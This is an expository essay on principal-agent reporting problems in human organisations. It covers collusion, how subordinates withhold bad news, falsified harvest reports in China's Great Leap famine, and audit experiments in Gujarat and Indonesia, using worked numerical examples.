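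The worker might instead pay the engineer not to test the parts at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from hiding a result. Skipping the tests would be harder to expose, because the engineer could truthfully say that he had found no faults.

In practice such deals seldom involve cash. Tirole's examples include workers who avoid making trouble for a helpful foreman, and defence contractors who give jobs to officials they have dealt with. A contractor can always say it hired the official for his talent. Tirole also cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found in studies of two French organisations that foremen mostly sided with their workers. This fits the theory, but a foreman might do the same out of loyalty or because he thought his workers were right. On the plantations, an attorney had a reason to defend an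 overseer he had hired, even without a favour in return.

Favours depend on two people continuing to deal with each other, so Tirole expects organisations to move supervisors around and bring in outside auditors or consultants. But outsiders often have less access to information. An engineer who is moved to a new workshop every six months to prevent friendships also has less time to learn which machines produce the faults.

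### Short chains and long chains

The importer could avoid most of these problems by reading everything herself, if she had the time. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites Downs's rule that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. Suppose each of her thirty suppliers sends a report that takes an hour to read, and she has ten hours, enough to read a third of each. If she hires five managers, each of whom reads six reports and writes a summary that takes her two hours to read, she still reads for ten hours, but managers who have read the full reports now choose what she sees. She gains if they choose better than she could by reading the first third of each report, and loses if they leave out what she most needs to know.

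A large organisation faces the same choice when it decides how many people should report to each manager. With 4,096 field staff and four subordinates per manager, a report takes six steps to reach the top. With sixteen subordinates per manager, it takes three. If 90% of a report's content survives each step, 53% arrives after six steps and 73% after three. But a manager with sixteen subordinates has only a quarter as much time for each, so less may survive each step. More reaches the top of the flatter organisation only if its survival rate per step is above 81%.

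The number of levels may also affect how much each manager passes on. Some economists have predicted that managers will pass up more ideas when there are more people above them to catch mistakes. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, studied about 10,000 assessments of employees' ideas at a large consumer goods company and found that in some cases middle managers passed up less in steeper hierarchies. In a laboratory study, people became much less willing to pass ideas up when they thought they had little control over the outcome. Fear of criticism for mistakes seemed to matter much less. People may treat a suggestion differently from a report on finished work, but if the same thing happens with reports, a longer chain loses more than the multiplication suggests. If each step preserved 80% of a report instead of 90%, only 26%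 would survive six steps.

Organisations often add levels anyway. In *People On People On People*, Light counts 17 layers of appointees in the US cabinet departments when President Kennedy took office in 1961, and 71 when President Trump took office in 2017. There were more departments by 2017, and a typical report would not pass through every layer, so these figures don't measure how much information was lost.

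A principal doesn't have to receive everything through the same chain. The importer can let the office manager summarise routine emails, which would otherwise take up the importer's week, and have the carriers send their certificates straight to her. A certificate takes a minute to read, and someone in the chain may have a reason to hide it.

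## Do subordinates hold back bad news, and what has it cost?

Subordinates often hold back bad news, even when nobody has threatened them. Some fear punishment, some hope for promotion, and some dislike delivering it. In most workplaces, this leaves the boss less informed. In China between 1959 and 1961, officials' false harvest reports contributed to a famine that killed at least 16 million people, though economists disagree about how much they contributed.

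### Ambition and trust

William Read (1962), in *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies*, studied 52 pairs of managers and their immediate superiors in three large American companies. He asked both how difficult the problems in the junior man's job were, and used the gap between their answers to measure how well the superior had been kept informed. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less his superior understood his difficulties. This link was strongest among managers who distrusted their superiors, but it also held among those who trusted them.

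Read never observed what the managers told their superiors, and a superior may misjudge a job because he doesn't listen. Charles O'Reilly's *The Intentional Distortion of Information in Organizational Communication* (1978) examined withholding more directly. In his laboratory work, people who distrusted the receiver of a message suppressed more information, especially if it reflected badly on them.

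John Athanassiades (1973), in *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Hierarchical Organizations*, treated distortion as something subordinates do for their own ends, and linked it to both insecurity and ambition. Either motive can produce the same report. A freight agent who leaves out three failed shipments may be hoping for a bigger contract or afraid of losing the one he has. If the importer promises not to dismiss him over one bad season, a frightened agent has less reason to hide the failures, but an ambitious one still wants to look better than his rival.

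### Bad news for a stranger

People also hold back bad news when they have no career at stake. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) showed this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*. Students waiting to take part in a study learned that another volunteer, who had not yet arrived, should phone home about some very good or very bad news. When the volunteer arrived, the students usually passed on the request to call, but they were much more likely to mention what kind of news it was if it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

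The student had not caused the bad news and would probably never see the volunteer again, so fear of punishment or hope of promotion can't explain the silence. In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested whether people hesitate because passing on bad news feels unpleasant. They had participants tell someone how he had done on an intelligence test. Participants took about twice as long to report a failure as a success when he could see them, but the delay disappeared when he could not. They seem to have worried less about the news itself than about how they would look while delivering it.

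If that holds at work, a written form should make it easier for a clerk to report broken crates. It would not help a clerk who expects to lose his job over them, because the form has his name on it.

### What employees say

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin asked 40 employees about their own silence. Thirty-four of them (85%) could recall a time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Twelve said they feared being labelled or seen in a bad light, 11 feared damaging a relationship, 10 thought speaking up would make no difference, and nine mentioned retaliation or punishment.

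This was a small group of professionals, and people may not know or admit why they kept quiet. Still, a boss who never punishes anyone has addressed only one of the reasons they gave. The belief that speaking up is pointless also fits Reitzig and Maciejovsky's finding about people who felt they had little control over the outcome.

### Yes men

In all these studies, the subordinate has something he would rather not say. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that even a subordinate who has nothing to hide and doesn't care what his boss decides can end up repeating her opinion back to her. He does so when she has no better way to judge his work than to compare it with what she already believes.

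Suppose the importer has to set next season's packing budget, and the shops' complaints suggest to her that £6,000 is about right. Her agent has examined the crates and thinks £3,000 would be enough. Each estimate is equally reliable, and they have nothing else to go on. She wants him to take care over his estimate, but she won't learn the right amount before she pays him. She therefore offers a bonus that shrinks with the square of the gap between his figure and hers. (The figures are invented, and this is a simplified version of Prendergast's model.)

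If he doesn't know what she thinks, his best guess at her figure is his own, because they are both estimating the same thing. He reports £3,000, and the bonus rewards him for looking carefully.

Now suppose she has let slip that she expects to spend around £6,000, and this remark is as good a guide to her view as either estimate is to the truth. To earn the bonus, he has to predict her figure. His own estimate can mislead him about it in two ways, since he may be wrong about the crates and so may she. Her remark can mislead him in only one way, so it deserves twice the weight:

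report = (£3,000 + 2 × £6,000)/3 = £5,000.

He need not plan a lie to arrive at this figure. He may feel that he is giving due weight to his employer's experience.

If the importer understands all this, her best decision is to spend £5,500, whereas with his honest figure she would have spent £4,500. Over many such decisions her spending would be right on average, because she allows for what he is doing. But her average squared error would be two thirds larger than if he had been honest, because she can't tell exactly how much of his report is her own opinion. If she mistakes his £5,000 for an independent estimate, she will also be far too confident, since it seems to confirm hers.

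The more the agent knows about the importer's opinion, the less she learns from his report. If he knows her exact figure, he repeats it and she learns nothing. She could pay him a flat fee, but that would remove his reason to open the crates as well as his reason to agree with her. Prendergast concluded that employers may have to accept weaker incentives to get honest opinions. It would be easier for the importer to keep her opinion to herself until the agent has reported.

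### Targets and record harvests

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. The state gathered farmers into large communes. About 41 million agricultural workers, a fifth of the total, left farming within a year, many of them to make iron and steel. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao had already forced Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who were in charge of economic planning, to confess publicly to their caution. The cautious leader of Henan province lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiastic supporter, rose to the Politburo. Officials everywhere could see which opinions their superiors wanted.

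From 1958 the central government also set unrealistically high grain-yield targets for most counties, and these varied by geographic zone. Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared nearby counties that had different targets because they were on opposite sides of a zone boundary. They found that higher targets led the state to take too much grain from farmers, which led to famine. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the target raised the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand people, which is more than the entire normal death rate of 10 to 13 per thousand.

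Local officials soon claimed to have passed the targets. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan announced a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September, officials in Qinghai were claiming 64 tonnes. Claims for rice rose from about 24 tonnes per hectare in July to about 450 in September. China's real average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare. People called these claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite, and the *People's Daily* celebrated them in hundreds of articles.

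The official totals were inflated too. Fan and colleagues list the 1958 harvests that 22 provinces reported to the central government alongside later, corrected figures. Every province had exaggerated. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13%, while Sichuan reported twice its actual harvest and Shandong four times. Together the 22 provinces reported about 417 million tonnes of grain when they had produced about 186 million.

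The leaders in Beijing did not believe all of this. In November 1958 the vice premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, told Mao that after allowing for exaggeration he expected 425 million tonnes, and 375 million at worst. The real harvest was about 200 million. Tan had discounted the reports, as Prendergast's model assumes a sensible boss will, but by far too little. Fan and colleagues blame the leaders' failure partly on wishful thinking, which the model leaves out.

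### From false harvests to real quotas

Until 1957 the state based its grain demands on normal yields, fixed for three years at a time. From 1958 it based them on estimates of the coming harvest, so an official who exaggerated the harvest also raised the amount of grain his county had to deliver. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that the central government required officials to procure 80 to 90% of any surplus.

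Suppose a county grows 100 tonnes of grain and its people need 80. If its officials report the true harvest, the surplus is 20 tonnes, the state takes 80% of that, and 84 tonnes remain. If they report 150 tonnes, the apparent surplus is 70. The state takes 56 tonnes and leaves 44, little more than half of what people need. (These figures are also invented.)

When officials could not find the grain they had reported, many accused farmers of hiding it rather than admit they had exaggerated. Officials searched homes, interrogated heads of households and withheld rations. Farmers did have a reason to hide grain, which made the charge believable. As a result, an empty store, the best evidence that the harvest reports were false, could be taken as evidence that farmers were lying.

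Between 1957 and 1959, the state's grain procurement rose by 40% while grain output fell by 13%, according to figures He and Wu take from Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward* (2005). *The Great Leap Forward* attributes 61% of the fall in output to the diversion of resources away from farming and to excessive procurement. Farmers who had too little to eat could not work as hard, so one year's excessive procurement reduced the next year's harvest. An official who exaggerated the harvest in 1958 therefore helped create a real shortage, which he then had to report or conceal.

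The false impression of abundance also influenced decisions in Beijing. In 1958 Mao worried about what to do with all the grain and proposed planting less of it. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares that year to 116 million in 1959. Net exports rose to 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s. That grain would have fed about 25 million people for a year at the official minimum ration of 165 kilograms each. Kasahara and Li (2019) estimate from county records that rising exports substantially increased death rates. He and Wu cite a later finding by Kasahara and Li that deaths above the normal level in 1960 would have been 27% lower if the state had kept its 1957 procurement policy.

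### How the news reached Beijing

Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths exceeded the 1955–57 average by about 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. Relief on a national scale came only in 1961.

A few local officials did report shortages to the centre in 1959. The leaders told them to find solutions themselves. Months later the same officials reported that they had the problem under control, although the famine in their areas had worsened. They had a strong incentive to report success because they were responsible for both fixing the problem and reporting whether they had fixed it.

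At a meeting in Lushan in the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the campaign and its false yield figures. The letter did not mention famine, but Mao still purged him. Officials who might have reported falling harvests saw that even a minister could be purged for criticising the campaign.

The government had few ways to learn about the famine except through these officials. It had closed the private grain markets, so prices could not rise to signal a shortage, and the press printed only good news. Local officials staged the tours on which leaders inspected the countryside. Even the National Bureau of Statistics depended on offices that local leaders controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, recalled advising the provincial offices to report whatever figures their leaders wanted, but to keep the genuine ones in case Beijing later asked for them. At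 least some provinces, then, had better figures than they sent.

In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of it on 24 October 1960. He sent senior colleagues to investigate other regions and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. His deputy, Liu Shaoqi, went back to his home district in Hunan in 1961 and found hunger and inflated yield figures. That year the government cut procurement, sent workers back to the farms and raised grain imports from about 66,000 tonnes to 5.8 million.

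### Did the centre know?

No record shows exactly what the leaders knew in 1959 and 1960, so Fan and colleagues tried to infer it from the leaders' decisions about grain. The central government decided how much grain to move out of each province, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much procured grain to sell back to the countryside. If provincial officials sent more grain to hungry areas while the central government kept taking it away, that suggests provincial officials knew something the central government did not.

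They tested this with provincial data for 1954 to 1966, allowing for permanent differences between provinces and for events that affected the whole country in a given year. The table shows what happened on average for every 100 tonnes that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 level.

| Year | Change in grain the centre moved out (tonnes) | Change in grain the province sold back to rural areas (tonnes) |
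|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1959 | +4 (may be chance) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (may be chance) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined harvests, the centre took much less grain from the affected provinces. Hubei normally supplied grain to other provinces, but after the 1954 flood it received 450,000 tonnes. In 1959 and 1960 the centre no longer adjusted for failed harvests, though provincial officials still sold more grain back where harvests had failed. Measuring the famine by deaths instead of lost output, Fan and colleagues found that in 1959 the centre moved more grain out of the provinces that suffered most.

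The right-hand column is good evidence that provincial officials knew about the shortages. The middle column is harder to interpret, because a government that knows about a famine may still choose not to act. Fan and colleagues think Mao would not have knowingly accepted millions of peasant deaths, since peasants were the base of his power and he later reversed most of his policies. Others judge him more harshly. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein, in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), calls Mao's conduct wilful, because he had tried to curb some of the campaign's excesses before the Lushan meeting and then abandoned that caution. Bernstein and Wu also note that Mao needed reports of record harvests to silence colleagues who opposed his plans. John Gladstone also had a use for good news, since he had told the newspapers that all was well on his plantations.

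In 1958 the government fixed the amount of grain each province had to supply to the centre, based on 1957 levels. Transfers might therefore have stopped responding to bad harvests even if every province had reported honestly. The new rules allowed exceptions for a catastrophe, so a well-informed government could still have acted, but the table alone can't show whether transfers failed to respond because the government didn't know about the bad harvests or because the quotas were fixed.

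The cut in planting is better evidence that the leaders were misinformed. Even a government that cared only about feeding cities and exporting grain would have wanted more grain, so it had no reason to plant 10% less unless it believed the harvest figures. But the cut is evidence only of what the leaders believed in late 1958 and early 1959, when they made the decision, and not of what they believed in 1960, after two bad harvests and some reports of lower output.

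### Fear and promotion in the counties

If fear made officials exaggerate, they should have exaggerated more where they had seen more people punished. He and Wu tested this with the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957–58, in which the Communist Party labelled nearly half a million people enemies, many of them officials who had criticised its policies. They found the number of victims for 1,389 counties and compared how each county changed after 1957, allowing for differences such as population, rainfall and grain yields.

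A county at the 75th percentile had 226 victims, compared with 55 at the 25th. During the Great Leap, the county with more victims was 11 percentage points more likely to be left with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person, and its death rate was about 8% higher. Its officials were also more likely to have a record yield reported in the *People's Daily*, but only by about two percentage points, and the evidence for that link is weaker.

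Counties that purged more people might have had more zealous leaders, who would have exaggerated anyway. But the link with deaths remained in counties where a new party secretary had taken over after the purge. Two earlier campaigns of repression, neither about grain policy, showed no similar link with the famine. He and Wu also compared counties on either side of the front line in the civil war of the 1940s. Those that the party captured later had more purge victims in 1957–58 and more deaths in 1960. These checks make fear a credible cause, though the 8% difference suggests it explains only a small part of why some counties suffered more than others.

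Hope of promotion probably mattered too. The party's Central Committee had full members and lower-status alternate members, who could still hope to move up. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, found that provinces led by alternate members procured more grain. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) reports that among leaders ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership, the gap in procurement was three times the average gap. An official just below that line had the most to gain from impressing Mao and a realistic chance of promotion. Neither result measures false reporting directly, since an ambitious official could take too much grain without exaggerating the harvest.

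This evidence doesn't show whether fear or ambition drove any one official. A county secretary who claimed an impossible yield might have expected promotion if he did and dismissal if he didn't. Discomfort with giving bad news could also have played a part, but historians can't measure it from the surviving records.

### A system that could not adjust

Meng, Qian and Yared (2010) estimate in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* that China grew about three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to stay alive, even though output per person had fallen by 15%. They also find that regions which grew more food per person had higher death rates that year, the reverse of the pattern in normal years.

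Their explanation is that the government could not easily collect new information or respond to it, so it set each region's quota from past harvests. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of food. Four years in five are normal, and in the fifth all harvests fall by 20%. The government wants everyone to eat equally well on average, but its quotas must stay the same every year.

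| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 225 | 150 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Taken or supplied by the state every year | −96 | −24 | +120 |
| Left to eat after a normal harvest | 129 | 126 | 120 |
| Left to eat after a bad harvest | 84 | 96 | 120 |

In this example, the most productive region has the least to eat after a bad harvest, even though nobody has lied or wanted anyone to starve. It loses 45 tonnes of its normal crop, compared with 30 in region B, but the state still takes the same quota. Better distribution would have prevented the shortage, because the total harvest of 300 tonnes is just enough to give each place the 100 it needs.

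False reports can also produce this pattern. Suppose the government can change its quotas every year but has to rely on what the regions tell it. After a bad harvest, regions A and B both claim normal ones, of 225 and 150 tonnes. The government wants to leave each region with 125 tonnes, so it takes 100 from region A and 25 from region B. That actually leaves region A with 80 tonnes and region B with 95. The more productive region again suffers more, so we can't tell from where people died alone which explanation is right.

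The two accounts also partly agree. Meng and colleagues say that the government was inflexible partly because officials and farmers had reasons to misreport, and that false reports could have made the famine worse. Fan and colleagues accept that the procurement system was rigid. They disagree about whether the government would have adjusted in time if its officials had told the truth. Its response to the floods of 1954 and 1956 suggests that it could have, but those floods hit only some provinces, and the government could send them grain from the others. In 1959 harvests fell almost everywhere, so the government would have had to reduce supplies to the cities, reduce exports or draw down its reserves.

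Inflexible quotas explain well why people died in places that had grown enough food, and they require no assumption about Mao's motives. But they don't explain why the government exported more grain in 1959 or planted less of it. Those were new decisions, and the false harvest reports explain both. Li and Yang study the earlier fall in output, which Meng and colleagues take as given. False reports probably contributed to that fall too, because they encouraged the leaders to move still more workers out of farming.

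### How far to trust the figures

All of these studies rely on records from the government whose reports were false. The statistical authorities corrected the harvest figures after the Great Leap, so the "real" output for 1958 is an estimate. The corrected figures still show the collapse, with 79% of counties in He and Wu's data growing less grain in 1960 than in 1957. Fan and colleagues' paper, a preliminary draft, gives two different figures for the rise in procurement in 1959, 10% and 14.5%.

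Whether China had enough food in 1959 depends partly on what counts as enough. Meng and colleagues used a survival threshold much lower than the official minimum ration of 165 kilograms. But a harvest of about 170 million tonnes would have provided even the official ration for roughly a billion people, and China had about 660 million. Some of the grain had to go to seed and animal feed, but the rest was probably still more than the ration required.

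Estimates of the death toll range from about 16 million to more than 30 million. Officials had reasons to hide deaths at the time, and local histories may still leave out politically sensitive figures. He and Wu found purge figures for only two thirds of the counties they searched, though the gaps were not linked to county death rates.

Researchers can check the death records against evidence that famine-era officials did not produce. Famines reduce births and kill infants, so later censuses show fewer people born in those years. In He and Wu's data, the famine cohorts were 26% smaller than those born just before. Fan and colleagues also used a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women, which asked about the children they had borne and lost. Provinces with higher official death rates tended to have smaller famine cohorts in the census, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.46, where −1 would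 be perfect agreement). Fan and colleagues still got broadly the same results whether they used the harvests, the official death rates, the cohorts or the survey.

The grain movements in their test have no comparable check. Their figures for transfers, stocks and grain sold back all come from a compilation that a government ministry published in 1981. Li Xiannian, who had been vice premier for economic planning, later said that local officials had often taken grain from state granaries without telling Beijing. If they also left this grain out of their records, provinces did more to relieve the famine than the figures show.

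## Which checks make agents' reports more accurate?

The Chinese government could not easily check the harvest reports it received in 1959, because the officials who wrote them also controlled the statistics offices and the inspection tours. Principals who can check often get much more accurate reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of industrial plants, and false reports that pollution was within the limit fell by about 80%. The previous auditors were also officially certified outsiders, so hiring outside auditors is not enough alone to make reports accurate.

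### When an audit is worth paying for

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when a principal should pay to check whether a report is true. In his model, the agent knows his own earnings, but anyone else must pay to learn them. Economists call this costly state verification.

Suppose the importer's agent also sells pottery for her in Porto. He takes in £10,000 in a good season and £4,000 in a bad one, and has agreed to pay her £6,000 or £2,000 accordingly. An audit costs £500. If she never audits, he will claim that every season was bad. If she audits every claim of a bad season, he has no reason to lie. She never needs to audit a claim of a good season, because he wouldn't lie to pay her more.

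In the best agreements in Townsend's basic model, the agent pays a fixed sum when he has done well and is audited only when he claims to have done badly. Ordinary loans are similar, since a lender usually doesn't inspect a borrower's accounts unless the borrower fails to pay.

The importer can save money by auditing at random. After a good season, an honest agent keeps £4,000. If he lies that it was bad and she doesn't audit, he keeps £8,000. Suppose that when an audit exposes him, she can take the whole £10,000. If she audits half of all claims of a bad season, he keeps £4,000 on average by lying, the same as by being honest, and she pays for half as many audits. If he dislikes risk, she can audit fewer. Townsend proved that random audits can improve on fixed ones, but how rare the audits can be depends on how much the agent has to lose.

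### Choosing an audit rate

A simpler case shows how the audit rate and the penalty fit together. Suppose a false report gains the agent £100, which he keeps either way, and costs him £1,000 if an audit exposes it. If the importer audits 10% of his reports, the average cost of lying is £100, which cancels the gain. At any higher rate, he does better by telling the truth. The general rule is:

audit rate needed = gain from lying / (chance that an audit exposes the lie × penalty)

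| Penalty | Rate needed if auditors expose every lie | Rate needed if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 10% | 20% |
| £400 | 25% | 50% |
| £200 | 50% | 100% |
| £100 | 100% | No rate is high enough |

The law may forbid large penalties, and the agent may have too little money to pay them. A principal who can't replace her agent may also be unwilling to punish him. If the agent can't pay, a bond from his backers can cover the penalty.

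A huge penalty would let the importer audit very few reports, but auditors also accuse honest people. Suppose they expose half of the lies they audit and wrongly condemn 10% of the honest reports. If a report is audited, lying then raises the agent's chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points, so with a £1,000 penalty the importer has to audit 25% of reports to deter lying. An honest agent would lose £25 per report on average, and might want higher pay in return.

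### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit yearly audits. Auditors had to measure each plant's emissions in three seasons and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

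The plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor could win business by being lenient. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, selected at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit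 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, but the colleges put the figure at 59%. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

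The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. An auditor who only wanted to make his client look good would have reported those low readings, so many auditors had probably written down a safe number without measuring anything.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, while the colleges found that 56% were. Under the new system, the gap was about five percentage points instead of 29. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better auditors.

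Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. But they argue convincingly that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still report a false reading under the pollution limit. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison.

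Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings count for less, but Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to be punished severely if its report was accurate. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in less than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

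### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested audits in 608 villages in Java that had government money to surface a dirt road. Each village's building team had to account for every rupiah, so anyone who stole money had to overstate what the team bought or paid in wages. After the villages received their grants but before work began, a randomly chosen group learned that government auditors would definitely inspect their projects. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4%.

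To find out what the roads had really cost, engineers dug ten sample holes in each one and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. Some material is lost without theft, for example when sand blows off a truck, so Olken also had four short test roads built to estimate these losses.

About 28% of spending on the road's main items was missing in villages with only the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19% in villages that expected one. Olken estimates the reduction at about eight percentage points across several versions of the analysis. The difference is more reliable than the two percentages, which depend on the test roads.

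The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have caused the improvement. Almost all of the overstatement was in quantities, not prices. Prices are easy to compare with what local shops charge, but checking how much gravel is in a road requires digging it up, which few people will do.

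Nearly a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which didn't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. In the formula, the audit rate was 100%, but the chance of exposure and the penalty were both low.

The strongest punishment may have been public embarrassment, because the auditors read out their findings at a village meeting. Olken estimates that in audited villages whose head was due for re-election within two years, only about 6% went missing. Election dates were not random, so those villages may have differed in other ways, but their leaders plausibly feared the voters.

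Olken also tried having villagers do the checking. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where builders explained their spending, some with an anonymous comment form attached. Attendance rose by about 40%. The invitations reduced missing wages, but total missing spending did not clearly fall. Olken attributes this to villagers having a personal reason to watch wages, while each could leave the checking of materials to others.

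The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out. When the village's own officials handed them out, they could give the forms to their supporters.

### Automatic monitors in China

A principal can also replace the human reporter with an instrument. China did this when it automated air-pollution monitoring, because local officials had reason to report low figures. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the readings before and after each city's switch. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The air was unlikely to have become that much dirtier on the day of the switch, so the earlier figures must have been too low. After the switch, people also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the old figures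 had led them to protect themselves less than they wanted to.

An automatic monitor stops officials from inventing numbers, but it measures only the air around it. An official could still try to clean the air near the monitor and neglect the rest of the city.

### Asking a second person

The importer may not need an auditor if someone else already knows the facts. Suppose her agent and a shopkeeper each tell her whether a shipment arrived intact, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and she began by thinking both answers equally likely, she can be about 99% sure when they agree (the odds are 81 to 1). But if both repeat the carrier's tracking page, which is right 90% of the time, the second report adds nothing, so she should ask each of them how he knows.

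The second person may also have interests of his own. When only one agent with a known bias advised the importer on packing, he could give her only a rough range. But Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, describe a result by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan that the principal can learn the right amount exactly if two or more experts know it exactly and the range of possible amounts is wide enough compared with the experts' biases. Marco Battaglini later worked out the precise conditions.

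Some of these arrangements rely on the principal punishing the experts when their reports disagree, by making a decision that both dislike. This fails if either expert sometimes makes an honest mistake, because their reports can then disagree even when neither has lied. Battaglini showed that with one kind of error and two experts biased in opposite directions, the principal can't learn everything. Ambrus and Lu showed that she can learn almost everything by asking each expert for a different part of the answer.

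In a small example of their method, the agent and the clerk each have a bias of £500 and almost always know the right packing budget. The importer divides the range from £0 to £10,000 into 16 bands of £625, each labelled with a letter and a number. The agent tells her only the letter of the right band and the clerk tells her only its number, without hearing each other. She then spends the amount in the middle of the band they have identified.

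| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0–£625 | £2,500–£3,125 | £5,000–£5,625 | £7,500–£8,125 |
| B | £8,125–£8,750 | £625–£1,250 | £3,125–£3,750 | £5,625–£6,250 |
| C | £6,250–£6,875 | £8,750–£9,375 | £1,250–£1,875 | £3,750–£4,375 |
| D | £4,375–£5,000 | £6,875–£7,500 | £9,375–£10,000 | £1,875–£2,500 |

If the right amount is £1,200, the clerk will say "2" and the agent would like her to spend £1,700. If the agent truthfully says "B", she will spend about £940. Any other letter would make her spend at least £2,800, which is further from what he wants, so he tells the truth. The layout works because bands in the same row or column are far apart, so neither man can exaggerate by a small amount on his own.

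If neither agent makes a mistake, the importer's expected loss is about 0.0003, in the squared units of the earlier examples, compared with 0.016 if she listened to one agent with the same bias and 0.0025 if she let him set the budget. But a mistake by either man could cost her thousands of pounds, so the scheme is only useful when mistakes are rare. Ambrus and Lu propose it as something a principal could set up, and don't claim that people normally give advice this way.

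It also fails if the two men collude. If both want her to spend more, they can agree to name C3, the next band up. Collusion is harder when their interests are opposed. If the agent wants her to spend £500 too much and the clerk wants her to spend £500 too little, no false answer would please both, so one would have to bribe the other.

They also help when reports are verifiable. An office manager who favours a rival freight firm might hide the agent's good certificates if they pass through his hands. But if both men have copies and write to the importer separately, the agent will send her the good ones and the manager the bad ones.

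### What a check can make worse

People who know what an auditor will look at may shift their misconduct elsewhere. In Olken's experiment, the auditors did not check who had worked on the roads, and project officials' relatives got more of the jobs in the audited villages. Olken reads this as a hint that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another, but notes that relatives may also have been more reliable workers. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have turned on its pollution filters for the day. Plants could not prepare in the same way for the recheckers, who came unannounced.

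A check can also discourage people who were already helping. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the Indonesian data and found that involving villagers greatly reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but had no effect where there was one. They argue that a credible official audit can undermine villagers' efforts. The audits may instead have already stopped the thefts that villagers could most easily have prevented.

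The freight agent might also become less open. He may, for example, stop phoning the importer when a carrier seems careless if her auditor starts treating every admission as a fault. She can reduce this risk by setting a much smaller penalty for failures he reports than for failures she discovers herself.

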